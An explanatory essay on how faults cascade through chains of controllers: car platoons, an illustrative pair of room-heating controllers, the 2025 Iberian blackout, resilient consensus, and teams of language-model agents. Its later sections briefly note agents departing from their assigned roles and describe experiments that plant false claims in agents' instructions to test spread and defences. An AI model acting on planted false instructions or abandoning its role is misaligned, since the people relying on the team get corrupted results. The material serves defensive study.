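In a line of vehicles, a disturbance mostly travels from front to back, so it can grow without a loop. If each vehicle enlarges the spacing error of the one ahead by 10%, a 1-metre error at the front becomes 1.1 metres at the first follower, 1.95 at the seventh and 2.14 at the eighth, exceeding a 2-metre margin. If each vehicle instead reduces the error by 10%, the eighth follower's error is only 0.43 metres.

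*SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) explains that a line of vehicles is string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass down it and string unstable if they grow. Testing one follower behind one leader may not reveal the instability, because a disturbance that grows by 10% between them looks minor.

The factor also depends on how fast the disturbance oscillates. *Suppressing secondary shock waves in jam-absorption driving via string-stable support vehicles* (2025) classes a line as unstable if it amplifies oscillations at any frequency. This instability can stay hidden in short lines. Suppose a slowdown consists of a 1-metre component that shrinks by 30% at each vehicle and a 5-centimetre component that grows by 10%. At the fifth follower the two add up to about 0.25 metres, and the line seems to be absorbing the slowdown. At the 39th follower, the growing component alone exceeds 2 metres. In *Model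 based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), a model fitted to a real car showed this pattern, damping a slowdown in lines of moderate length but amplifying it in longer ones.

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. They drove seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers for more than 1,200 miles behind a lead car. In one test, the lead car switched between 55 and 49 mph, holding each speed for at least 30 seconds. The researchers then fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour and found all seven string unstable, meaning that changes in speed can grow as they pass down a line of such cars.

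In a road test of one model, seven identical cars followed a leader. A 6 mph disturbance at the front grew to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23% per follower, before the last car's cruise control switched itself off. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), a review, gives 19 mph for what appears to be the same test, which would be about 18% per follower. According to the review, the last car had dropped below the minimum speed for its cruise control. Control therefore returned to the driver when the disturbance was largest. None of the cars had a fault in the usual sense, since each was following its manufacturer's rule.

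The fitted model shows where the growth comes from. Leaving out sensor delay, each car accelerates at

*k*₁(*s* − *η* − *Tv*) + *k*₂(*v*′ − *v*),

where *s* is the gap to the car ahead, *v* the car's own speed and *v*′ the speed of the car ahead. The desired gap is *η* at rest and grows by *T* seconds of travel. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly the car reacts. From this rule, one can show that no oscillation grows exactly when

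*k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* ≥ 2.

In an example from Gunter and colleagues, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 0.2 and *T* is 1.5 seconds, so the left side is only 1.05. Swings that repeat about every 21 seconds then grow by 12% at each car. Raising *T* to 2.4 seconds makes the line string stable, but fewer cars then fit on the road. If *T* is zero, each car tries to keep a fixed distance at every speed. The left side is then zero, and no choice of *k*₁ and *k*₂ makes the line string stable.

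Cars can follow more closely if they also exchange data by radio. In the simulations of *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), errors grew along the line at a time gap of 0.2 seconds but not at gaps above 0.4 seconds. At 30 m/s, a gap of 0.4 seconds is 12 metres and a gap of 2.4 seconds is 72 metres. But the shorter gap depends on the radio link, so lost or false messages are a new way for one car's fault to reach the next.

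### When each controller optimises only its own part

A predictive controller uses a model to predict the effects of its possible actions, applies the best one and repeats this at the next time step. When several such controllers share a plant, their objectives matter as much as the information they have.

Suppose two rooms each have a unit that can heat or cool. The ducts are badly laid out, so one unit of heating warms the unit's own room by 1 degree and the other room by 1.5. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the rooms' errors in degrees, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ the heating, with negative values for cooling. At each tick,

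new *x*₁ = *x*₁ + *u*₁ + 1.5*u*₂ and new *x*₂ = *x*₂ + *u*₂ + 1.5*u*₁.

Each controller plans one tick ahead, minimising its room's squared error at the next tick plus its squared effort. The two exchange plans until neither can do better by changing only its own, so the plans they carry out form a Nash equilibrium.

If room 1 is 1 degree too warm and room 2 is 1 degree too cold, the equilibrium is for unit 1 to cool by 2 and unit 2 to heat by 2. Room 1's new error is 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 degrees, and room 2's is −2. Both errors have doubled, and they double again at every tick. This happens even though the controllers have perfect models, full information and no faults. The system is unstable because each controller does not account for its effect on the other room, which is larger than its effect on its own room.

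Cooperative controllers still set one unit each, but both minimise the sum of the two rooms' costs. From the same start, unit 1 heats by 0.4 and unit 2 cools by 0.4. Room 1's error becomes 1 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.8 and room 2's becomes −0.8. Both errors shrink by a fifth at each tick, even though each unit pushes its own room away from its target.

The difference depends on the strength of the coupling. If each unit changed the other room by only 0.5 degrees, the self-interested controllers would also be stable, and the errors in this example would fall by a third each time. In this design, they fail when a unit affects the other room between one and three times as much as its own. The numbers would be different for controllers that look further ahead, but each controller would still ignore the harm it causes its neighbour.

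Cooperation creates its own vulnerability to faults. Suppose unit 1 heats by 0.4, which makes sense only in combination with unit 2's action. If unit 2 stops at that moment, room 1 goes from 1 degree too warm to 1.4.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's summary of the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes a cascade in which generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, and each disconnection raised the voltage further.

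The mechanism involves reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between the coils and capacitors of an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the nearby voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one can produce it. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that reactive power cannot travel far without large voltage differences, so operators have to control voltage locally. A central controller can set the targets, but the equipment that meets them must be nearby.

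About 70% of Spain's generation that day was wind and solar, mostly in the south-west. These plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Only ten conventional power stations, few of them in the south-west, were adjusting the voltage dynamically. That number was lower than usual because one plant had a fire and a replacement did not connect in time.

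| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power and voltage oscillate in two separate episodes. Operators damp the oscillations, which raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
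| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The operators responded to the oscillations in the standard way. They reconnected lines to strengthen the network and cut exports to France, both of which left lines more lightly loaded. They also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the oscillations. The oscillations died away and the voltage stayed within its limits, but the network had less room for a further rise in voltage.

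The renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so when they then cut their output, they also absorbed less reactive power. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates this reduction at about 100 MVAr. The Granada transformer was absorbing another 165 MVAr when its overvoltage protection disconnected it.

Voltage on the 400 kV network at Granada was 417.9 kV at that moment, well below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. But a plant's relay, the device that disconnects it, often measures voltage on the plant's side of a transformer. Suppose the transformer's ratio is 1.70, set earlier when the voltage was lower. It would then convert 417.9 kV to 245.8 kV, just above the 245 kV limit for Spain's 220 kV network. A control room that checks only the 400 kV network would miss this overvoltage. The equipment that adjusts the ratio typically waits 30 to 120 seconds before each step,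 far too long for a cascade this fast.

Albustami and Taha express the chance of spread as the voltage rise at a relay divided by the margin left before it trips. Suppose each MVAr lost at Granada raises the voltage at some other relay by 0.02 kV. Losing 165 MVAr then adds 3.3 kV. A relay with a 5 kV margin keeps its plant connected, but one with a 3 kV margin disconnects it, and the network loses that plant's absorption as well. The relay does nothing until the voltage reaches its threshold and then disconnects the whole plant at once, whereas disturbances in the small-gain loop grew or shrank in proportion.

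Several local devices did roughly this, each responding to its own measurements:

| Local device | What it did | Effect on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Plant overvoltage relay | Disconnected the plant to protect its equipment | Removed reactive absorption, which raised the voltage at other plants |
| Fixed power factor control | Kept absorption in proportion to output | Reduced absorption when output fell, although the voltage was rising |
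| Rooftop solar inverter | Switched off at high voltage | Changed the flows between networks and left some transmission lines more lightly loaded |
| Automatic load shedding | Cut off customers when the frequency fell | Removed loads that absorbed reactive power, which raised the voltage |
| Protection on the lines to France | Disconnected when the two sides fell out of step | Kept the disturbance out of the rest of Europe |

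Some of these devices had faulty settings, and others worked as designed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel found overvoltage thresholds below the required level at some plants, and that some relays tripped instantly where a short delay would have let a spike pass. The load shedding followed its specification, but engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, not excess voltage. Bialek adds that blocking it would not have prevented the blackout. He also says the panel could not establish why most plants in the 12:33:17 group disconnected, so overvoltage protection may not explain every trip.

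The panel judged manual control too slow for the last 38 seconds, so people could not have stepped in once the cascade was under way. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and operators had to switch in the rest by hand. Automatic control by the conventional generators was fast enough in principle, but that morning several met their reactive power reference in less than 75% of samples. Spanish rules did not specify how quickly the generators had to respond and set no financial penalty for missing the reference.

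Good local control may do little to protect a power grid when a neighbouring grid fails. In Portugal, renewable plants above 1 MW helped to control voltage, and no generators disconnected before 12:33:18, but the Portuguese grid collapsed with Spain's a few seconds later.

The panel attributed the blackout to several interacting factors rather than a single root cause. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists oscillations, gaps in voltage control, different national voltage practices, rapid falls in output and generator disconnections among them. The UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) disputes two popular explanations. It reports the panel's finding that even much higher inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept the two grids in step. It also rejects the idea that too much renewable energy caused the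 collapse, since the plants could have controlled voltage if the rules had required it. The Spanish operator had identified this gap in the rules and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. Bialek goes further than the panel and sees an underlying institutional cause, which is that Spain expanded renewable generation faster than it adapted the operation of its grid.

The panel's recommendations address most of the links in the chain:

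- Generators should respond to the voltage itself wherever possible, instead of keeping a fixed power factor.
- Operators should automate the switching of shunt reactors and monitor their reactive power reserves in real time.
- Spain should keep its 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV, the range used elsewhere in Europe.
- Generators should smooth rapid changes in output.
- Grid operators should check the settings of protective relays and investigate unexpected disconnections during normal operation.
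- Small solar installations should stay connected through brief periods of high voltage.
- Emergency plans should cover rapid voltage rises as well as shortages of generation.

These recommendations are voluntary. Spain has acted on the main one, and began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025.

### Containing the spread

Weaker coupling reduces the disturbance that reaches the next controller. In the shelf example, a flexible joint that lowers A's gain from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the product of the gains from 0.72 to 0.36 and the bound on amplification from 3.6 to about 1.6. A longer time gap between cars has a similar effect. On a grid, equipment that absorbs reactive power close to a plant can offset the loss of that plant before the voltage rises elsewhere.

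A chain can damp disturbances as a whole even if some of its parts amplify them. If five cars in a row each amplify an oscillation by 10%, it grows to 1.61 times its original size, but a sixth car that multiplies it by 0.6 reduces it to 0.97 times the original. *Suppressing secondary shock waves in jam-absorption driving via string-stable support vehicles* uses specially controlled cars in this way, and Gunter and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single autonomous car eliminated stop-and-go waves on a ring track. The fifth car still experiences the full 1.61, so the damping has to happen before the disturbance exceeds any car's safety margin.

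Margins stop a disturbance only if it isn't growing. In the line of carts, if the disturbance is multiplied by 1.1 at each follower, doubling the margin from 2 to 4 metres only moves the first violation from the eighth follower to the fifteenth. If the factor is 0.9, the original margin protects a line of any length. On a grid, the margin also changes from minute to minute. Losing 355 MW near Granada might have been routine at a lower voltage. The share of local failures that a system keeps from spreading, which the earlier comparison with central control depended on, can therefore change even when the system's design doesn't.

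Albustami and Taha propose that operators compute these margins continuously by predicting how far each possible event would raise the voltage at every relay. In simulations on four standard networks and a 2,000-node network that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, the method flagged every event that caused a further disconnection within the time in which the relays act. If data on a relay are missing, the method reports that it cannot certify the plant as safe. That could happen often, because grid operators frequently don't measure the voltages at plants' relays.

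A delay can be useful in a protective device, although it is a fault in a controller. If a voltage spike lasts 0.3 seconds, a relay that waits 0.5 seconds keeps its plant connected, while a relay with no delay disconnects it. Modern electronic compensators typically respond within a tenth of a second and conventional generators within a few tenths, so both can start lowering the voltage before the delay ends. The delay can only be as long as the plant's equipment can withstand the excess voltage.

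If a disturbance is growing and nothing can damp it in time, the only option left is to cut the connection it travels along. The protection on the lines between France and Spain did this, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. Separation doesn't rescue the part already failing, and each part must be able to run alone afterwards. Running alone is difficult even when engineers have time to prepare. During the restoration, several attempts to restart regions of Spain as separate islands failed, and operators had to re-energise them from neighbouring areas.

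The designer of a convoy of carts can choose in advance where it will split. When the spacing error passes 1 metre, the rear half brakes while the front half continues. The gap at the split must be long enough for the first cart of the rear half to stop even if the cart ahead of it stops instantly, and the carts behind must be able to brake together without colliding.

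## How one controller's failure spreads through messages

A faulty controller can also mislead others without physical contact. If one cart reports a speed limit that is too high, the carts that rely on its report may drive too fast, even though their own sensors, motors and software work correctly. How far the error spreads depends on what each receiver does with a message before acting on it or passing it on.

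### Averaging and a stuck value

Controllers that need to agree on a number, such as a common speed, often do so by averaging. At every tick, each cart replaces its value with the average of its own and those of its neighbours, the carts it exchanges messages with. If every cart follows this rule and messages can travel between any two carts, directly or through others, the values converge on one number between the lowest and highest starting values.

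Suppose carts A, B and C are all neighbours. A starts at 1 m/s and B at 1.2 m/s, but C's controller is stuck and reports 3 m/s at every tick. After one tick, A and B are both at 1.73 m/s. The difference between their speed and 3 m/s then shrinks by a third at every tick, and after ten ticks both are at 2.97 m/s. Adding working carts slows this down but doesn't prevent it. With nine working carts and one stuck one, all neighbours, the difference still halves about every seven ticks.

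The same thing happens in any connected network with one stuck member. The values can settle only when each working cart's value equals the average of its neighbours' values. If one working cart's value is the furthest from 3 m/s, its neighbours' values must be equally far from 3 m/s, and so must their neighbours' values, and so on through the network to C. C's distance is zero, so every cart must settle at 3 m/s.

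### Discarding extreme values

One defence is to ignore the most extreme reports. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, a 2017 paper on network structure, sets out the standard rule, known as W-MSR. The designer chooses *F*, the number of faulty neighbours that each controller should tolerate. At every tick, each controller then does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values.
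2. Among the values above its own, it discards the *F* highest, or all of them if there are no more than *F*.
3. Among the values below its own, it discards the *F* lowest in the same way.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Here is one tick of the rule for five carts that are all neighbours, with *F* = 1 and cart E stuck at 3 m/s.

| Cart | Starting value | Values it discards | New value |
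|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.15 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.0 and 3.0 | 1.2 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.0 and 3.0 | 1.2 |
| D | 1.3 | 1.0 and 3.0 | 1.2 |
| E | 3.0 | Stuck | 3.0 |

From then on, only A's value changes, and it approaches 1.2 m/s. E does not directly affect the result, because every working cart discards E's report.

E could also report something less extreme, such as 1.25 m/s, and some carts would keep its value. But a cart can keep a faulty value only if it lies within the range of the working carts' values. If a cart keeps a faulty value above its own, it must have discarded *F* values at least as high. At most *F* − 1 of those can come from other faulty neighbours, so at least one comes from a working cart. The same argument applies to values below its own. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) explains that the cooperative robots in a suitable network therefore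 agree on a value between their own lowest and highest starting values.

The working carts may not agree on the exact average of their starting speeds. The four working carts started with an average of 1.15 m/s and settled on 1.2 m/s. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) notes that no resilient algorithm can guarantee the exact average.

Filtering keeps the agreed value within the range of the working controllers' proposals, so the agreement is guaranteed to be safe only if every value in that range is safe. If 1.0 and 1.3 m/s are both safe speeds, every speed between them is safe too. But suppose the carts are agreeing on how to pass a pillar in the middle of an aisle, and some propose passing 1 metre to the left while others propose 1 metre to the right. They could compromise on zero, which is within the range but would send them straight into the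 pillar.

### How many links the filter needs

Discarding extreme values can also block honest information. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, give an example that, with eight carts, has two groups of four. Each cart exchanges messages with the other three in its group and with only one cart in the other group.

Suppose the carts in one group start at 1 m/s and those in the other at 2 m/s. With *F* = 1, each cart receives a single value that differs from its own, and discards it. The groups never agree, even though no cart is faulty, because no cart hears enough from outside its own group. Yet the network looks well connected by the usual measure, since cutting it in two would require removing four carts.

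A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. The two-group network is only 1-robust. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem that the filtering rule works, however the faulty nodes behave, if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust and no working node has more than *F* faulty neighbours.

To tolerate one faulty neighbour, the network must therefore be 3-robust. Five carts that are all linked to each other meet this condition, because one of any two separate groups has at most two members, and each member of that group has at least three neighbours outside it. Four carts can't meet it, because they can form two pairs in which no cart has more than two neighbours outside its pair. A 2-robust network isn't always enough, because for every positive number of faults *F*, some 2*F*-robust network fails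 to reach agreement under the rule, according to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022).

Engineers may also struggle to tell whether a large network is robust enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that checking whether a network is *r*-robust is coNP-complete for any *r* of 2 or more, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. They also show that robustness goes together with ordinary connectivity in three common models of random networks. The two-group case is therefore unusual among random networks, but it may be more common in a building, where carts in two halls exchange most of their messages within their own hall.

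If a network has too few links for the filter, each controller can instead keep giving some weight to its own starting value. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* studies this approach. If A and B in the three-cart example take half of each new value from their starting value and half from the average, they settle at about 1.53 and 1.63 m/s. They no longer agree exactly, but the stuck cart can't pull them all the way to 3. In a simulated network where every agent had three neighbours and two agents were malicious, this method outperformed the filter.

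### Lost signals

A controller can also cause trouble by failing to receive a message. Karimadini and Lin study this for divided tasks in which the order of events matters. They assume the designer has split the task correctly and ask what happens if one agent loses an event it shares with others.

When an agent loses an event, the divided task can survive only if the event is "passive" for that agent, meaning its copy of the signal was redundant. The agent must receive the event from another agent, not from its own sensors or actuators, and if it forwards the event, every recipient must have another source. The agent can then remove the event from its part of the task and continue. If the event isn't passive, the agent is still a required participant but can't take part, so the shared event can no longer happen.

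Redundancy is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose A's controller detects when A has cleared the crossing and B's controller starts B's entry. A gate receives both events and lets B enter only after A has cleared. If the gate stops receiving A's signal, the loss is passive, because the gate neither produced nor forwarded that signal. However, no device then receives both events. The gate's only remaining task is to let B enter, so B may enter while A is still in the crossing.

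The designer can prevent this by also sending A's signal directly to B's controller. B then has the correct order even if the gate doesn't. In general, every condition for splitting the task correctly must still hold without the lost event. In particular, wherever the task depends on the order of two events or on a choice between them, some agent must still have both.

With two agents, one can fail completely without stopping the task if all its events are passive. The other agent must then have information about every event, so it could have done the whole task alone.

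At the crossing, losing a signal the gate needs can be safer than losing a redundant one. If A's own sensor stops working, the event "A has cleared" never occurs, so the gate stays shut and B waits. In the dangerous case, the gate carried on without the signal. Karimadini and Lin test whether the team can still do the whole task, which includes liveness, so a design can fail their test and still be safe. Their result covers lost events but not false ones. If A's controller wrongly signals that the crossing is clear, B enters in the correct order and still hits A.

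### Errors in the work of language-model agents

Teams of agents built on large language models mostly exchange text, which often contains no numbers to sort or fixed events to wait for. A false statement spreads when another agent uses it as a premise, perhaps after rewording it.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed MAST, a taxonomy of such failures, from runs of seven popular frameworks for building agent teams. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST covers 1,642 execution records and 14 kinds of failure. Human annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The 14 kinds fall into three categories, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises roughly as follows.

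| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent departs from its task or role, or has no clear point at which to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | A conversation restarts or drifts off the task, or an agent ignores what another has told it |
| Task verification | Nobody properly checks an intermediate or final result |

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar failures among agents that estimate probabilities together. In one case, peer criticism eliminated a correct minority view. In another, the later stages of a pipeline produced a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence. In a third, agents seeking consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates.

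The first case shows that discussion has the same weakness as the numerical filter. Both rely on the assumption that the extreme view is more likely to be wrong. If four of five agents have read the same mistaken document, the fifth agent's correct answer is the outlier.

The frameworks in MAST give all agents a common workspace and a common orchestrator, an agent that divides the task and combines the results. Agents that act for different people have neither. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some MAST failures then disappear, such as the loss of a shared conversation history. Others get worse, and new ones arise from private information and from conflicting loyalties, where an act that is faithful to one person may be a failure for another.

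### What the 17-fold figure measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tries to compare ways of organising a team under equal conditions, which MAST, a classification of failures, does not do. The study first appeared in December 2025, and they have since revised it. It covers 260 configurations across five architectures, six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every configuration had the same tools and a similar computing budget, so a team had to share what a single agent could use alone.

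The architectures differ in who communicates with whom. Independent agents work in parallel, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. Decentralised agents all debate one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents.

The researchers report an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams, estimated from execution traces, the records of what the agents wrote and did. These factors represent the extra computation caused by failures between agents, not the increase in wrong answers. Errors on whole tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

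The last column below divides each architecture's overall failure rate by that of a single agent.

| Architecture | Tasks completed | Estimated trace-level amplification | Relative failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

These ratios are slightly lower than the published range, perhaps because they are averages over all tasks. A 17-fold increase in failed tasks would be impossible here, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the time and a team that failed every task would have only 1.87 times that failure rate.

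The trace-level factor also predicts performance poorly. It is a single constant for each architecture, used for every benchmark. In a statistical model that included other measures such as overhead, the factor had no significant effect of its own, though it seemed to matter more on tasks where a single agent already did well. The architectures differed less on a direct measure of factual errors. Those with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer errors than a single agent on average, while independent agents made 4.6% more.

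Whether a team outperformed a single agent depended heavily on the task. The next table gives the relative change in performance, so a rise from 35% with a single agent to 63% with a team counts as about 80%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
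| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

In the financial tasks, different agents could study a company's filings, news and operations at the same time. The planning tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the last. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item, while a team assigned agents to unnecessary research and inventory checks. Dividing these tasks used up the budget without making any step easier.

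Independent agents did 57% better than a single agent at financial analysis, despite their amplification factor of 17.2. They also did better on command-line tasks than a centralised team, which has a much lower factor. The software and command-line results are rough, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks and the typical uncertainty was about 20 percentage points either way.

The study's most reliable finding is that teams help less when a single agent is already good. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents tended to make performance worse. All nine models date from 2025, and newer models can do much more alone. If the threshold still holds, fewer of these tasks would benefit from a team today.

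### A model of cascading errors

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow one false claim as it passes from agent to agent. Their model resembles those for the spread of infectious diseases. Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* currently relies on the claim. At each round, an agent that relies on it drops it with probability *δ*. An agent that doesn't yet rely on it may adopt it from any agent whose output it reads, with probability *β* for each one that relies on it. The next value of *s*ᵢ is therefore

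(1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − *βs*ⱼ)],

where the product runs over every agent *j* that agent *i* reads. The product is the chance that none of them passes on the error.

While the error is still rare, it grows if

*βρ* > *δ*.

Here *ρ* is the spectral radius of the communication network, which measures how strongly the network's links reinforce a signal. If *n* agents all read one another's messages, *ρ* is *n* − 1.

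For decentralised teams, the values that best fitted the experiments were *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025. If four such agents all read one another, *ρ* is 3 and *βρ* is 1.11, more than 40 times *δ*. If one agent starts with the error, each of the others has a 37% chance of relying on it after one round, 69% after two and 87% after three. To stop this growth without changing *δ*, the designer would have to reduce *β* below 0.0083.

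The growth condition can miss a cascade in a chain. If each agent reads only the one before it, no message returns to its source, and *ρ* is zero. The condition then predicts no lasting growth, but an error can still pass through every agent once and reach the final result. Similarly, a disturbance reached the back of the line of vehicles without a loop. Xie and colleagues describe their criterion as a heuristic, not a guarantee for a deployed system.

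They tested six widely used frameworks by placing a plausible but false piece of background information in the instructions of the agent that starts the work. In five of the six, every agent eventually relied on it, even in some teams with a designated reviewer. The pattern depended on the structure:

- In a chain, the error advanced one agent at a time.
- In a star, where a hub exchanges messages with all the workers, it spread suddenly once the hub had adopted it.
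- In a mesh, where agents broadcast to one another, it reached everyone within about three steps.

In the two star frameworks, an error that began at the hub reached 100% of agents, while one that began at a worker reached 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other. An orchestrator can therefore contain a worker's error but remain a single point of failure when the error is its own. This is consistent with the lower trace-level factor for centralised teams in Kim, Gu and colleagues' study, although that study doesn't show what happens when the orchestrator itself is wrong.

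Whether an error spreads also depends on how it enters. The near-universal spread came from errors in an agent's standing instructions, which agents are meant to follow. A false claim inserted plainly as an ordinary message rarely survived into the final result, except in one framework's logic and calculation tasks, where it survived in 46.7% of runs. Errors presented more persuasively usually got through. These results show that a cascade can happen easily under certain conditions, but they don't measure how often agents' own accidental mistakes spread.

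Xie and colleagues also argue that correcting an error later takes more work. When they intervened at steps 2, 4 and 6 of one workflow, an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work already contained the error. This measure counts work done before the intervention, so it would rise with delay almost regardless of how agents respond to correction. It shows how much work there is to redo, but not whether the agents have become harder to persuade.

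### Stopping errors in the message layer

Xie and colleagues' defence checks messages between agents without changing the network that connects them. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through any claim that follows from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the defence returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence, and the sender must rewrite the message. If several rewrites fail, the defence removes the claim.

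The operator can choose how to treat the remaining claims, which are uncertain. The fastest setting passes them on with a warning label. The balanced setting checks only those from influential agents, such as agents that combine results. The strict setting checks them all. The table compares these settings with three simpler defences.

| Defence | Final results free of the planted error | Usable results free of it | Tokens per usable result |
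|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Guardrail on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Guard on the order of agents | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The last two defences kept out most errors, largely by preventing the team from finishing. Returning individual claims kept the useful parts of a message, so most teams could finish their work.

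Detection alone barely helped. When the checks remained but could no longer block claims, only 3.1% of results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The checks still used many tokens because the system kept analysing messages that it then let through.

The defence has its own shared point of failure, because a false claim that it confirms enters the record and may lead the system to block true claims that contradict it. Performance varied between frameworks. In one of the star frameworks, the fastest setting kept only 58.3% of results free of one type of planted error. Xie and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence. Checking messages while the team works also takes time. The strict setting averaged 218 seconds for each usable result, compared with 92 for self-review.

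### Predicting spread from each agent's response

The cascade model uses the same *β* and *δ* for every agent in a team. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead measure each agent separately and combine the measurements, a method they call Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA).

REPA runs a team of agents twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error added. Another language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. From many such pairs of runs, REPA estimates how strongly each agent responds to a change in its input. If agent 1 passes on 80% of a change and agent 2 passes on 50% of what it receives, a chain of the two passes on 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. If messages reach the final agent by several paths, REPA adds the contributions of each path.

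REPA uses a matrix for each agent because one kind of error can turn into another. For example, a factual mistake in the input may lead to an irrelevant answer. This is similar to multiplying the gains of two carts that carry a shelf. But agents exchange a finite number of messages, so REPA can treat each repeat of a feedback loop as a new step and doesn't have to assume that the loop is stable.

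Yu and colleagues tested three models from the Qwen family in six kinds of workflow, including chains, debates, hierarchies and meshes. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly each was predicted to respond to an error, then by how strongly it did respond. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.84, where 1 means they are identical. A regression that predicted the final output directly from the initial error, ignoring the steps between, had a correlation of 0.47. Knowing how the agents are connected helps to predict which conditions are more vulnerable.

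The size of the effect was harder to predict. REPA's average error was 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly better than the direct regression's 0.25 to 0.26. Across ten subject areas, REPA's rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. An engineer could therefore use it to decide which of two teams to strengthen, but not to certify that an error will stay below a given level. The measurements depend on a language model's scores, which Yu and colleagues checked against stronger models. They note that this check doesn't validate the older scoring method behind some of their predictions.

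The experiments also show that an error does more damage when it enters through a shared input. When all the agents that read the shared input received the same error, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Agents can correct another agent's mistake if their own information is sound, but when they all have the same wrong information, they have nothing to check it against. Containment relies on agents failing independently, and adding more agents that read the same source doesn't provide that independence.

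Even the largest model, which was the most accurate in every workflow when there were no errors, still lost 21 to 33 points when its teams shared a wrong input. The size of the drop also depended on the workflow's structure. With the smaller Qwen2.5 model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with feedback.

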